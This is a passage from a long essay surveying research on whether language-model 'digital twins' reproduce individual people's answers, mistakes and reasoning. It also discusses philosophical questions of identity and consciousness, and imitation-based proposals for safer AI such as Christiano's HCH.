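The 500 earlier answers apparently contained little information about the new questions, which partly explains the twins' low correlation. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical program separately on each outcome, using the same records plus other participants' real answers. The program needed about 180 of those real answers to match the twins, which had none, and even with 650 its average correlation stayed below 0.29.

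### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The "85 percent" in one paper and the "0.20" in another don't conflict, because they measure different things. The first is a ratio of exact matches. The second is a correlation across people on a single question. The first version of Park and colleagues' paper also reported a much higher correlation, but it compared answers across questions for a single person. Suppose that nearly everyone approves strongly of honesty, mildly of zoos and not at all of junk mail. A twin that gives these average answers for everybody will correlate well with each person across the three questions, but its answers will contain no information about how people differ on any one of them.

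The studies also disagree on a test they share, which is whether a twin is closer to its own person or to a generic model, so their different measures cannot fully explain their conflicting results. Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the generic model. Park and colleagues found the same for twins given demographic details, but twins given interviews and survey answers were closer to the person, agreeing with the person 73 percent of the time and with a generic model 64 percent of the time.

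The questions probably matter most. The General Social Survey asks about lasting attitudes and circumstances, which people mention when they tell their life story and which relate directly to their other survey answers. A life story is much less useful for predicting whether someone will share an article she has never seen. Park and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the extra data improved their twins' survey answers but not the twins' choices in the games.

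How closely the data relates to the question seems to matter more than the kind of data. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews and survey answers predicted the rest of the survey equally well, although interviews did better on people's background and work, and surveys on their attitudes. Peng and colleagues had a lot of data, but much of it came from personality tests, which may have little to do with fees, news articles or privacy.

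Newer models may also help. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, but the highest correlation they got was 0.232. All of these models are older than Claude Opus 5.5. Separating the effect of the model from that of the questions would require running Claude Opus 5.5 on Peng and colleagues' questions, which is possible because their data are public. Testing the older models on the interviews would be harder because, as Peng and colleagues note, the interviews are not public.

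### Twins that reason too well

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) examined whether digital twins make human-like mistakes. They used the Twin-2K-500 dataset to build twins with six models and tested them on 17 tasks. The twins' average accuracy was between 68 and 72 percent, but their correlations with people's answers to individual questions were mostly below 0.30, and no better than chance on about half the tasks.

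The people in the dataset had shown 16 well-known effects, mostly errors of judgement. The twins reproduced 5 to 11 of them, depending on the model. In one task, the experimenter mentions a number and then asks how many African countries there are. People's estimates drift towards that number. It hardly affected the models' answers, and twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, 99.95 percent of the time. In another task, about 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk, even though refusing is more dangerous. In the five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures, 0.2 to 9.4 percent of the twins refused.

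These are failures of person fidelity, though they would count as successes if the aim were competence. They are also hard to correct with more data about the person. She may never have mentioned that she doesn't know how many countries there are in Africa, and a model that can give the correct number has to predict both that she would be wrong and what she would guess instead. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, since DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the effects and the older DeepSeek models reproduced 7.

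A developer could hide some of the problem by adjusting the twins' answers until their overall spread looked human. Zhang and Ma tried this in a study of personality, and it made the correlations with individual people's answers worse, because the adjustment can produce the right number of anxious twins without matching them to the people who are anxious. A correction that compared twins' answers with those of a sample of real people helped more, but mainly with average scores.

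Zhang and Ma also tested whether each question was as strongly related to a personality trait in twins as in people. No questionnaire passed this test as a whole, and more than half of the questions differed significantly. For example, saying "I worry a lot" might be more closely linked to other signs of anxiety in twins than in people, some of whom worry but sleep well. A twin and its original can then get the same anxiety score from different combinations of answers.

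### Judges who know the person

Questionnaires force a twin to choose among a few answers. To test how well a model copies someone's open-ended thinking, researchers have mostly asked people who know that person to tell the model's responses from the person's own.

In an early attempt, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked him and the model the same ten philosophical questions. They collected four answers from the model to each question, without discarding bad ones, and asked 425 people to pick out Dennett's from the five. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The 25 experts on his work averaged 51 percent and readers of philosophy blogs 48 percent, according to *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023). Participants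 without either background did not do significantly better than guessing.

Experts failed to pick out Dennett's own answer about half the time, which is striking because GPT-3 is very weak by current standards. But an expert who chose one of the model's answers had judged only that it sounded more like Dennett than his real answer did. That is evidence that the model had learned his style and some of his usual views, but it does not show that he would have accepted the model's argument, or that the model could have reached a new argument that he would make.

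*Individual Turing Test* (2026) compares judges who know the person being simulated with judges who don't. Seven acquaintances and five strangers chose among replies to everyday messages and questions about personal opinions. The real person wrote some of the replies, and models with access to that person's data wrote the others. The acquaintances picked the real replies most often, while the strangers preferred one of the simulations to the real replies. Twelve judges are too few to measure how good the copies were, but the difference is what one would expect if the models sounded human without sounding like that particular person.

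In *Who are you?* (2026), the judges could ask questions of their own. Twenty friends and colleagues of the author chatted with two participants and had to decide which was him. They chose him over a system built to replicate him in 13 of 20 rounds, and chose the system over one of his friends in 7 of 10. These samples are too small to support much of a conclusion. Judges guessing at random would pick the author at least 13 times in 20 in about 13 percent of such experiments, so it is not clear that the actual judges could tell him from the system.

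A twin can also pass or fail a conversation test for reasons unrelated to how it thinks. A friend who asks "Where did we have lunch on Friday?" will expose a twin that reasons exactly like the original but has no record of the lunch. A twin that uses the person's slang and in-jokes may pass a short chat even if it disagrees with the person about most things that matter. In a stronger test, the person would answer the same difficult questions in private on two occasions, and evaluators would compare the twin's answers with both sets.

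People also present themselves differently to different audiences. *TwinVoice* (2025), a set of tests for digital twins, therefore separates public posts on social media from private conversations. A twin that does well on someone's posts has learned her public voice, which might be very different from how she talks with her family.

### What companies are selling

Although these questions are unsettled, investors are already funding startups that simulate people. Peng and colleagues report that Simile, which is based on Park and colleagues' research, recently raised $100 million, and that Aaru and other such startups have valuations of around $1 billion. Enthusiasts hope that twins will answer surveys faster and more cheaply than people, without getting tired. They also expect twins to negotiate, work or even date on someone's behalf.

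When Peng and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only two earlier studies that had directly tested whether twins could stand in for the people they copy, one by Park and colleagues and one by Toubia and colleagues. In both, the researchers tested twins they had built themselves. Peng and colleagues tested the general method, not any company's product. A company with better private data might build better twins, but these studies give customers no direct evidence of that.

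On Peng and colleagues' questions, the average answer of all the twins estimated the average human answer only about as well as a survey of ten people would have. This matters for market research, where a client may only need the group's answers to be right. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, twins with interviews and survey answers were good at telling large effects from small ones, but they exaggerated effect sizes by a median factor of 4.9, which is a problem for companies that use twins to try out an advertisement or a policy.

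A clone of a single executive has to answer as that person would. More than 1,000 people at Circle can consult Jeremy Allaire's chatbot, but the number of users doesn't show whether it does. Allaire could check by answering a sample of his employees' questions himself before seeing the chatbot's replies. To learn what the clone adds, he would also need to compare it with a cheaper, ordinary chatbot that knew only his job and his company. In Peng and colleagues' results, most of the twins' apparent accuracy could be achieved without any personal data.

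### A copy of today's answers

Even a perfect twin would start to go out of date as soon as the person learned something new. A developer can keep adding her recent emails to the record, but then the twin changes only after she does. To change as she would, it has to react to new experience as she does, and the answers she gives today are little evidence of how she would react.

Two people who give the same answers today may respond differently to new evidence. Suppose two radiologists both think that a certain kind of nodule has a 20 percent chance of being cancer. One has seen 10 such nodules, 2 of them cancerous, and the other has seen 1,000, 200 of them cancerous. If each sees another cancerous one and simply updates her count, the first moves to 3 in 11, or 27 percent, and the second moves to 201 in 1,001, which is still about 20 percent. Copies built from their earlier answers would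 be identical, so at least one would no longer match its radiologist. Asking how sure they were would have helped here, but it is harder to find a question that reveals how someone will react to a divorce, a promotion or a serious mistake.

Twins also seem to make little use of the date. Zhang and Ma gave twins survey data from different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, and gave some of them the date and information about what was happening at the time. The models usually recognised this information, but it hardly changed how well they predicted people's answers. One model's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whichever information it was given.

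Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, offers a way to think about this. His paper is one author's conceptual framework, with no experiments of its own. He divides what an observer sees of a person into six parts: the machinery that produces her behaviour, her dispositions (such as values and style), her memory, the way experience changes her, the situation she is in, and events with lasting consequences for her. In simplified form, there are two rules:

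- response = a draw from P(response | current state, situation)
- next state = a draw from K(next state | current state, situation, events)

A survey or a short chat tests only P, the rule for how a person responds. The radiologists in the example give the same answers for now, but their states differ and will develop differently under K, the rule for how a person's state changes.

Brunet scores a copy by how well a judge can tell it from the original, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Thirteen correct choices out of 20 give a score of 0.3. He expects the score to depend on the judge and the length of the test. A copy that matches only the person's style and values may fool a stranger for a few minutes, but someone who has known the person for years may notice over several months that the copy never changes its mind, never holds a grudge and never gets tired of a subject.

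Close relatives may also care more about some differences than others. Brunet cites a study of 248 people caring for patients with neurodegenerative diseases, in which losing moral character made patients seem like different people more than losing memory did. If the same is true of digital twins, relatives would mind a twin that forgot a holiday less than one that was too nice. Peng and colleagues found that twins tend to give socially desirable answers.

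A copy and its original will have different experiences, so they should drift apart even if both rules are right. Brunet therefore thinks it is a mistake to compare a twin with what the person did six months later. He compares people to the weather, where nobody can forecast a particular day that far ahead but a good model still gets the climate right. If a woman had a 60 percent chance of accepting a job and turned it down, a twin that accepts it may still be faithful, provided it also had a 60 percent chance of accepting. One decision can hardly test that, and she will never face the same decision again with the same history. A tester therefore has to combine many similar situations and assume they are similar enough.

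Brunet's boldest conjecture is that being easy to reset makes a copy less lifelike over time. A person has to live with the consequences of what she says, but an operator can reset a clone after an embarrassing mistake. If the clone knows this and acts accordingly, Brunet expects it to lack the caution and commitment that people develop. He earlier called this a theorem but now presents it as a conjecture that depends on several assumptions, including that caution is hard to fake for long without having something to lose. That assumption looks doubtful for text, because language models were trained on a great deal of writing by cautious people and can imitate it with nothing at stake.

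Brunet knew of no study that had judges interact with a clone for weeks or months to see when they noticed a difference. He proposed tests lasting from 10 minutes to 6 months, with strangers, colleagues and close relatives as judges. The person being cloned would answer the same questions repeatedly over the same period, so researchers could separate the clone's errors from ordinary changes in the person.

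It is harder to train a twin to change as the original person would than to test whether it does. The developer would need records from before and after many events in the person's life, but most people rarely change their minds about anything important. A model would have to fill the gaps using other people's reactions to events such as a divorce or a lawsuit. Even if the twin began as a good copy, it might then change the way a typical person with the same history would.

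## Whether the same output means the same thinking

Even a digital twin that gave every answer its original would give might reach those answers in a way that she never would. The case for taking this possibility seriously has three steps:

1. Many different processes can produce the same recorded output.
2. Training adjusts a model until its output matches the record, whatever process the model uses.
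3. A close match is therefore not enough to establish process fidelity.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is debatable, because matching output can still be good evidence if few other processes would have produced it. A test is therefore more informative when it can rule out more rival processes.

### Two ways to add

Someone adding 38 and 47 in columns adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 4 and 1 to get 8. Someone else rounds 38 up to 40, adds 47 to get 87, and subtracts 2. Both get 85, and the two methods would give the same answer to any other sum, so a list of correct answers cannot show who used which method.

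Suppose two people both get 85 for the same sum, one by adding in columns and the other by rounding a number up by 2 and taking away the 2 at the end. Their mistakes could show that they use different methods, since the first person gets 75 if she forgets to carry, and the second gets 87 if she forgets to take away the 2. Their timing would differ too, because 34 + 43 is easy in columns but rounding hardly helps with it. A record that includes mistakes and timing therefore rules out more processes than the answers alone, though never all of them. For example, a model trained on such a record could do each sum perfectly and then add errors and delays at the rates it had learned from people.

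*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small neural networks that each draw one picture by computing the colour of every point from its position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures. A bred network and a trained network could draw practically the same skull but were organized very differently inside. Changing a single weight in the bred network might open the skull's mouth and leave the rest intact, while similar changes in the trained network tended to distort the whole picture.

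These networks are tiny, and it is only a hypothesis that large language models are as disorganized inside. But further training also changes weights, so two copies of a person that give the same output today could develop very differently as they learn.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. It could pass a conversation test of that length, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers who wrote the conversations had done all the thinking.

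Nobody could build this machine. If a judge could type any of 10,000 sensible remarks at each turn, 20 turns would allow 10<sup>80</sup> conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block accepted that the machine was physically impossible. But he was asking what intelligence is, and he thought a machine that could exist in principle was enough to show that intelligence involves more than behaviour.

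No physical system can store a reply to everything, so a copy that does well in long and varied conversations must work out many of its replies from something more general. That general method may still differ from a person's. Short tests rule out much less, because a table with 100 entries can answer 100 fixed questions. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested reproduced a classic experiment on default options but not a new one, perhaps because they remembered the classic experiment's results.

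### Goals and mistakes

A similar problem arises in working out what a person wants from what she does. A developer who wanted a copy of a radiologist that shares her goals but avoids her mistakes would have to tell the goals from the mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the developer cannot do this from behaviour alone, even knowing what the radiologist would do in every possible situation.

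They describe a person with two components. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1, according to how much she wants it. A planner p turns those scores into a policy π, and it contains all her reasoning ability and all her biases. An observer sees only the result:

p(R) = π

Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy regardless of the reward.

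Suppose a radiologist always orders another scan when she sees a small nodule and never orders one when the lungs are clear. Each row of this table describes her behaviour perfectly.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To protect patients without wasting scans | Sensibly, except that a past lawsuit makes her overrate the danger of small nodules |
| To do exactly what she does (1 point for each of her actual choices, 0 for any other) | She picks the action with the most points |
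| To avoid exactly what she does (−1 point for each of her actual choices, 0 for any other) | She picks the action with the fewest points |
| Nothing (0 points for everything) | She follows fixed habits |

More observations cannot eliminate any of the four rows, even though the first sounds right and the others sound absurd. A copy that only has to predict her could use any row, but a machine built to help her get what she wants could not. If it used the third row, for example, it would avoid everything she chooses to do.

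Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. The three absurd explanations need little more than a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. The sensible one also has to specify exactly how large each of her biases is. For example, irrelevant numbers are known to affect how much people will pay for things, and this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity may therefore favour the absurd explanations.

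Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and they support this with qualitative arguments. They do prove that, given a reasonable programming language, simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and always chooses badly.

One reply is that people work out each other's goals all the time and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can do this because they share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, for example that someone who keeps twisting the lid of a jar probably wants it open. They hope a few modest assumptions like this will let a machine learn the rest from data. Assuming that people usually choose somewhat sensibly would be enough to eliminate the third row.

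Harder cases remain when two explanations are both sensible. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that both show their cards. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, think from his confidence that he has the winning pair, and want to flatter him by letting him win.

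Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would help show what she wants. With the better hand, she would call if she wanted money and fold if she wanted him to win. Evidence about how she thinks could also help, such as whether she calculates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But to get that evidence from her brain, a researcher would have to know which activity represented the cards and which represented Bob.

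### Centaur

Psychologists have argued about the same problem since the release of Centaur, a language model meant to capture human thinking in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues trained Centaur on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments on subjects such as memory, learning and gambling (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*, 2025). They rewrote every experiment as text. A typical record describes two slot machines, B and C, and continues with lines such as "You press C and get −8 points".

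The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, left its weights unchanged and trained extra ones numbering 0.15 percent of the total. Training penalized only errors in predicting people's choices, so the model did not have to learn to predict the instructions or the points. Training took about five days on one graphics chip.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that differed from those in its training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar game with magic carpets, another added a third slot machine to a game with two, and another used logic questions based on a law school entrance test. The table shows the average penalty per choice, where lower is better.

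| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third slot machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The specialised models are formulas that psychologists designed for particular kinds of experiment. The penalties in the first row mean that Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 64 percent, while the specialised models gave it 57 percent. Centaur outperformed them in all but one experiment. However, psychologists normally fit such formulas to one person and then predict the same person's later choices, so the formulas were at a disadvantage when tested on people they had not been fitted to.

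Training on people's choices also made Centaur's internal activity a very slightly better predictor of brain activity, even though the training included no brain data. When people read sentences in a scanner, the correlation rose by about 0.007 on average.

Binz and colleagues call Centaur a foundation model of human cognition and write that it can predict and simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". They say the next step is to turn it into a unified theory of cognition, which suggests that they do not yet regard it as one.

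### Trying to break it

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that it had inhuman abilities. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly recall about seven, and it could be made to give a reaction time of one millisecond. Centaur's training data, Psych-101, includes experiments on how many digits people can remember, so it contained evidence of the human limit. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock, which shows the same time as an analogue clock but works differently inside.

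*Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that a model could behave like a person in such tests without explaining anything about people, though the paper praises Psych-101 as a resource. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method would work on any data with statistical regularities, including data not produced by people.

Other critics tested whether Centaur uses the task at all. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* found that Centaur still predicted people's behavior well without crucial parts of the instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the four experiments on which Centaur had done best. In one of these experiments, people learn which trees grow well in which of two gardens. One altered version had no instructions, another replaced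 them with an order to choose J every time, and a third kept only the sequence of choices.

Centaur beat the specialised models on all four experiments in the first two versions, and on two of the four when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat her last choice.

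The version with only the choices is the best evidence for this, because it contained nothing about trees or gardens. The other two are weaker evidence. The version without instructions still described each tree and the points it earned, so a careful reader could have worked out the task. The version with the misleading instruction tested obedience, but Centaur was trained to predict what participants do. If someone is told to press J and the record shows her pressing other keys, the best prediction is that she will keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur also did significantly worse with all three versions than with the original text, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed. They accept this and do not think their results invalidate the general approach.

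Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving like them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two slot machines whose odds swap halfway through a game. Suppose a player chooses the first machine for 55 rounds and the second for the next 45. A rule that always predicts her previous choice is right for 98 of the last 99 rounds, but a program that played by this rule would never switch machines. The driving clones that relied on a driver's previous action had the same weakness.

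Namazova and colleagues therefore let Centaur play whole games by itself, with these results:

- In the game with the swap, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it chose the same machine to the end. Llama, without the extra training, was worse at predicting choices but better at switching.
- In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect.
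- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, players have to discover a sorting rule that later changes without warning. Centaur had not trained on this test and made far more errors than people do.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task by itself, and reported that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points versus 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two results may be compatible, since a player can explore the right amount on average but at the wrong times. If so, their test was too easy to reveal the problem.

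In the game with the swap, Namazova and colleagues asked the models to predict choices generated by a simple learning formula rather than by people. Centaur still predicted them better than Llama did, which gives some support to the complaint that its method would work on any regular data. Binz and colleagues have evidence against this complaint. In a game about guessing other players' moves, Centaur was right 64 percent of the time about humans but only 35 percent about an artificial player, and people show a similar gap.

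*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states the principle behind these criticisms: agreement with data supports a claim only if the test could have shown the claim to be false. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. In a comparison covering 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where the human data had shown none. The second figure suggests that the models produce effects nearly everywhere, which makes the first figure weak evidence that they respond as people do.

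Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Binz and colleagues had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's results before publication. However, Binz and colleagues' original paper partly answers the complaint that prediction explains nothing, because it uses Centaur to find an explanation.

Binz and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings by four experts, some more reliable than others. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 processed the records and generated a possible explanation: people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. A formula based on this strategy scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. They then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had missed. In these cases, people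 had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings when a more reliable expert liked it. A new formula that blended the two strategies scored 71.7.

A model that predicts well is useful here even if it doesn't think like a person. But its predictions reveal little about the process behind them. A short formula and a network with 70 billion weights fitted the same choices about equally well, so at least one of them doesn't work the way people do.

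### What thinking aloud can rule out

A record of what people were thinking may rule out some of the possible explanations for their choices. Suppose someone chooses a certain 3 points over an 80 percent chance of 4 points, although the gamble is worth 3.2 points on average. She may feel that 4 points are hardly better than 3, give too much weight to the chance of getting nothing, or have a rule against gambling when she can have something for certain. If she says "I always take the sure thing", the third explanation becomes more likely.

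In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested whether think-aloud remarks help a computer find better explanations of people's choices. They used recordings of 72 people who thought aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles. A language model wrote possible explanations of each person's choices as short programs, then tried to improve on the best one so far, using feedback on how well it had performed. In one condition the model had only the choices, and in the other it also had the person's remarks.

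With the remarks, the best program was a better fit for 59.7 percent of people on choices left out of the language model's prompt, and the average improvement was statistically significant. The remarks also changed the kind of explanation for 69.4 percent of people. For example, more than half of the programs that directly compared the values of the two gambles were replaced by programs that first combined each gamble's gains, losses and probabilities into an overall value.

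The better fit is evidence that the remarks contain useful information, since misleading remarks should have made the fit worse. They may help partly by showing a person's preferences, such as how much she dislikes losing, while revealing little about how she decides. The change in the kind of explanation is harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues do not report how often the best program would change type if they reran the search on the same data, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

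An explanation that fits both people's choices and their remarks can still be wrong. The shoppers who chose stockings by their position gave other reasons, so a program based on those reasons would have misrepresented how they chose. Thought traces can therefore narrow down the possible processes considerably for deliberate decisions, but much less for processes that people cannot report.

### The same mistakes

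Mistakes can also be evidence about the process, as with the two ways of adding. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday events. In one problem, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The right answer is colder, because the soup is not on the stove.

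People got 71 percent of the problems right, and small changes in wording had large effects. On a problem like this one, 79 percent of people answered correctly when it was about coffee, but fewer than 1 percent did when it was about stew. People who saw a problem again tended to make the same mistake, so these errors were not just lapses of attention.

Language models did poorly on many of the same problems that people find hard. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model from Google, was the most like people. Across 22 kinds of problem, its results correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89. Some of the most capable models resembled people less because they avoided common human mistakes. GPT-5.2, for example, got 87 percent of the problems right.

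Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. If a problem says that a painting is north of Ali, changing "north" to "south" should change the answer, but changing "painting" to "mountain" should not. To find which heads respond to which kind of change, they ran a model on the altered problem, copied the activity of one head into a run on the original problem, and measured how much the answer shifted.

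Switching off the heads that responded most to content, such as "painting" or "mountain", made the models' answers much less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded most to abstract relations, such as "north", had less effect than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models resemble people because of pattern matching, and that people probably also rely heavily on it when reasoning about everyday events.

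The evidence about the models is fairly strong, because it comes from changing their internal activity and observing the effect. But switching off the content heads also lowered accuracy, so some of the loss of resemblance to people may reflect general damage. Studdiford and Lupyan have only answers from people, and say they cannot examine human mental representations directly. Their claim that people and models share a mechanism therefore still depends on similar output.

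Sharing many odd mistakes with people is better evidence that a model thinks like them than sharing right answers, since fewer processes would produce the same mistakes. But the models learned from human writing, so they may have picked up the patterns in people's mistakes without the process behind them. Researchers could test the claim further by using the model's inner workings to predict new human mistakes, then checking whether people make them. Studdiford and Lupyan did something close to this when they found that the content heads' activity helped predict people's accuracy on problems left out of the analysis.

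### Would the copy be her?

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that a future superintelligence might reconstruct a dead person from whatever records remained, such as brain scans, recordings, her writing and other people's memories of her. Even if the reconstruction behaved exactly as she would have, people could still disagree about whether it was conscious, meaning that it had experiences of its own, and whether it was the same person.

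Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, including how it interacts with other mental states, and not by what it is made of. They would therefore say that the reconstruction is conscious if the right processes are going on inside it, even if it runs on a computer. Chalmers thinks that consciousness is more than function, but he argues that a system with the same detailed organization as a conscious brain would have the same experiences. His argument does not cover a system that only matches her words, so it leaves open whether a machine like Block's would have any experiences.

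An opponent might say that consciousness depends on the biology of living brains. On that view, even a perfect simulation of her brain would have no experiences, just as a simulated storm produces no rain.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Binz and colleagues assume functionalism without defending it, and that a purely behavioural comparison could rate a thinking system and an unthinking one as equal. The objection applies with more force to consciousness. Functionalists and their opponents can expect the same behaviour from the reconstruction, so no behavioural test can decide between them. Asking the reconstruction whether it is conscious will not help either, because the original would have said yes, and a faithful copy will say the same whether or not it is true.

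Whether she has survived is a further question. People who think a person consists of her memories, character and plans may accept the reconstruction as her if it preserves enough of them, while those who think a person is a particular living body will call it a replica. The second view seems more natural if the original is still alive, because she and the copy could be in different rooms and disagree. A defender of the first view can answer that a copy continues a person's life only when nobody else has a better claim to be her. The reconstruction's behaviour cannot settle the question, because on either view a perfect one would answer to her name, describe her childhood and insist that it was her.

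## Imitation of humans as a route to safer AI

A copy of a person could make AI safer without being conscious or the same person as the original. Some researchers hope that a system that acts as a trusted person would, in steps people can follow, will also have that person's limits and scruples. If a radiologist would never falsify a report, a faithful clone of her wouldn't either. If the clone also writes down its reasoning, a colleague could catch a bad decision before it affects a patient.

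### Doing what the user would do

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the simplest proposal, a machine he calls a copycat. It predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does the same. To define "its situation", Christiano imagines the user operating the machine by remote control, so that her actions take the same form as the machine's. If the task is too hard for her, she can get help from a simpler AI, and the copycat learns to imitate the two together.

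A system that perfectly imitated its user would not try to take over the world unless the user would, and nobody would have to define a good outcome for it. The user may have information that the system lacks, but Christiano thinks the system can predict her actions from what it observes. Experiments by Ortega and colleagues suggest that this is riskier than it sounds, because their model treated its own guesses as if they reflected an expert's knowledge.

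Christiano's main objection is that a real machine cannot match a person exactly, and its closest match may be a bad one. Suppose a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds 95 percent of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5 percent. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can knock the pile over exactly as the person does. One common measure of mismatch penalizes a robot that always does the same thing by the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the person would do it. The penalty is about 3.0 for failing every time and infinite for stacking slowly, since the person never stacks slowly. A robot that always fails is therefore the best imitation by that measure, although its owner would much prefer one that succeeds slowly. Similarly, a clone that lacks a radiologist's skill at finding faint tumours might match her most closely by imitating her careless reports.

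In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that the human do the task in a way that is easier to imitate. He describes a game between a human, Hugh, and two AI systems, Arthur and Eva. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses which attempt was whose. Training rewards Arthur for passing as Hugh. Hugh has to complete the task every time, but otherwise tries to pass as Arthur. If the task is stacking blocks, Hugh would learn to stack them slowly. Arthur then gains nothing by knocking the blocks over, because Hugh never does.

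Neither AI gets a reward for what happens in the world, which Christiano thinks makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. But Arthur can learn only what he and Hugh can both do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur cannot learn to move at all. Hugh also stops working as he normally would, so the game loses some person fidelity, though it keeps his judgement about what is acceptable.

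### A person consulting copies of himself

A perfect copy of one person can do only what that person can do. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes a way around this limit. A person named Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

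Suppose a hospital asks Hugh whether to replace its scanners. He might ask the machine how many tumours the old scanners miss, how much new ones cost and what else the money could buy. The copy that gets the first question might ask for a summary of each relevant study. Each copy has to do only a small part of the work, but together they could produce a more careful answer than Hugh could alone.

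Christiano offers this as a precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment" and admits it has many problems. A version built with a real prediction program could not be more capable than that program, and he doesn't know whether it would even be as capable. Hugh also has to decide how far to trust the answers he gets. If he is cautious, the system is more likely to reflect his interests but will get less done.

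One reader objected that the definition may fit more than one machine. If Hugh always repeats the machine's answer, a machine that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no" both fit the definition. Limiting the number of levels would solve this, since the last copy would have to answer alone.

Small errors are harder to remove. If each copy asks three further questions and this continues for six levels, the system produces 1,093 answers. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, about one answer will be wrong, and the copies that rely on it may not detect the error.

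### Supervising the steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), writing for the research organization Ought, wanted people to supervise how an AI system reaches its answers instead of rewarding it for good results. In their example, someone wonders whether to take iron supplements. A system could clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each one was a randomized trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarize the rest. People would demonstrate or correct each step and trust the answer because the steps made sense.

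People already trust many things because they understand how those things work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it in space, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

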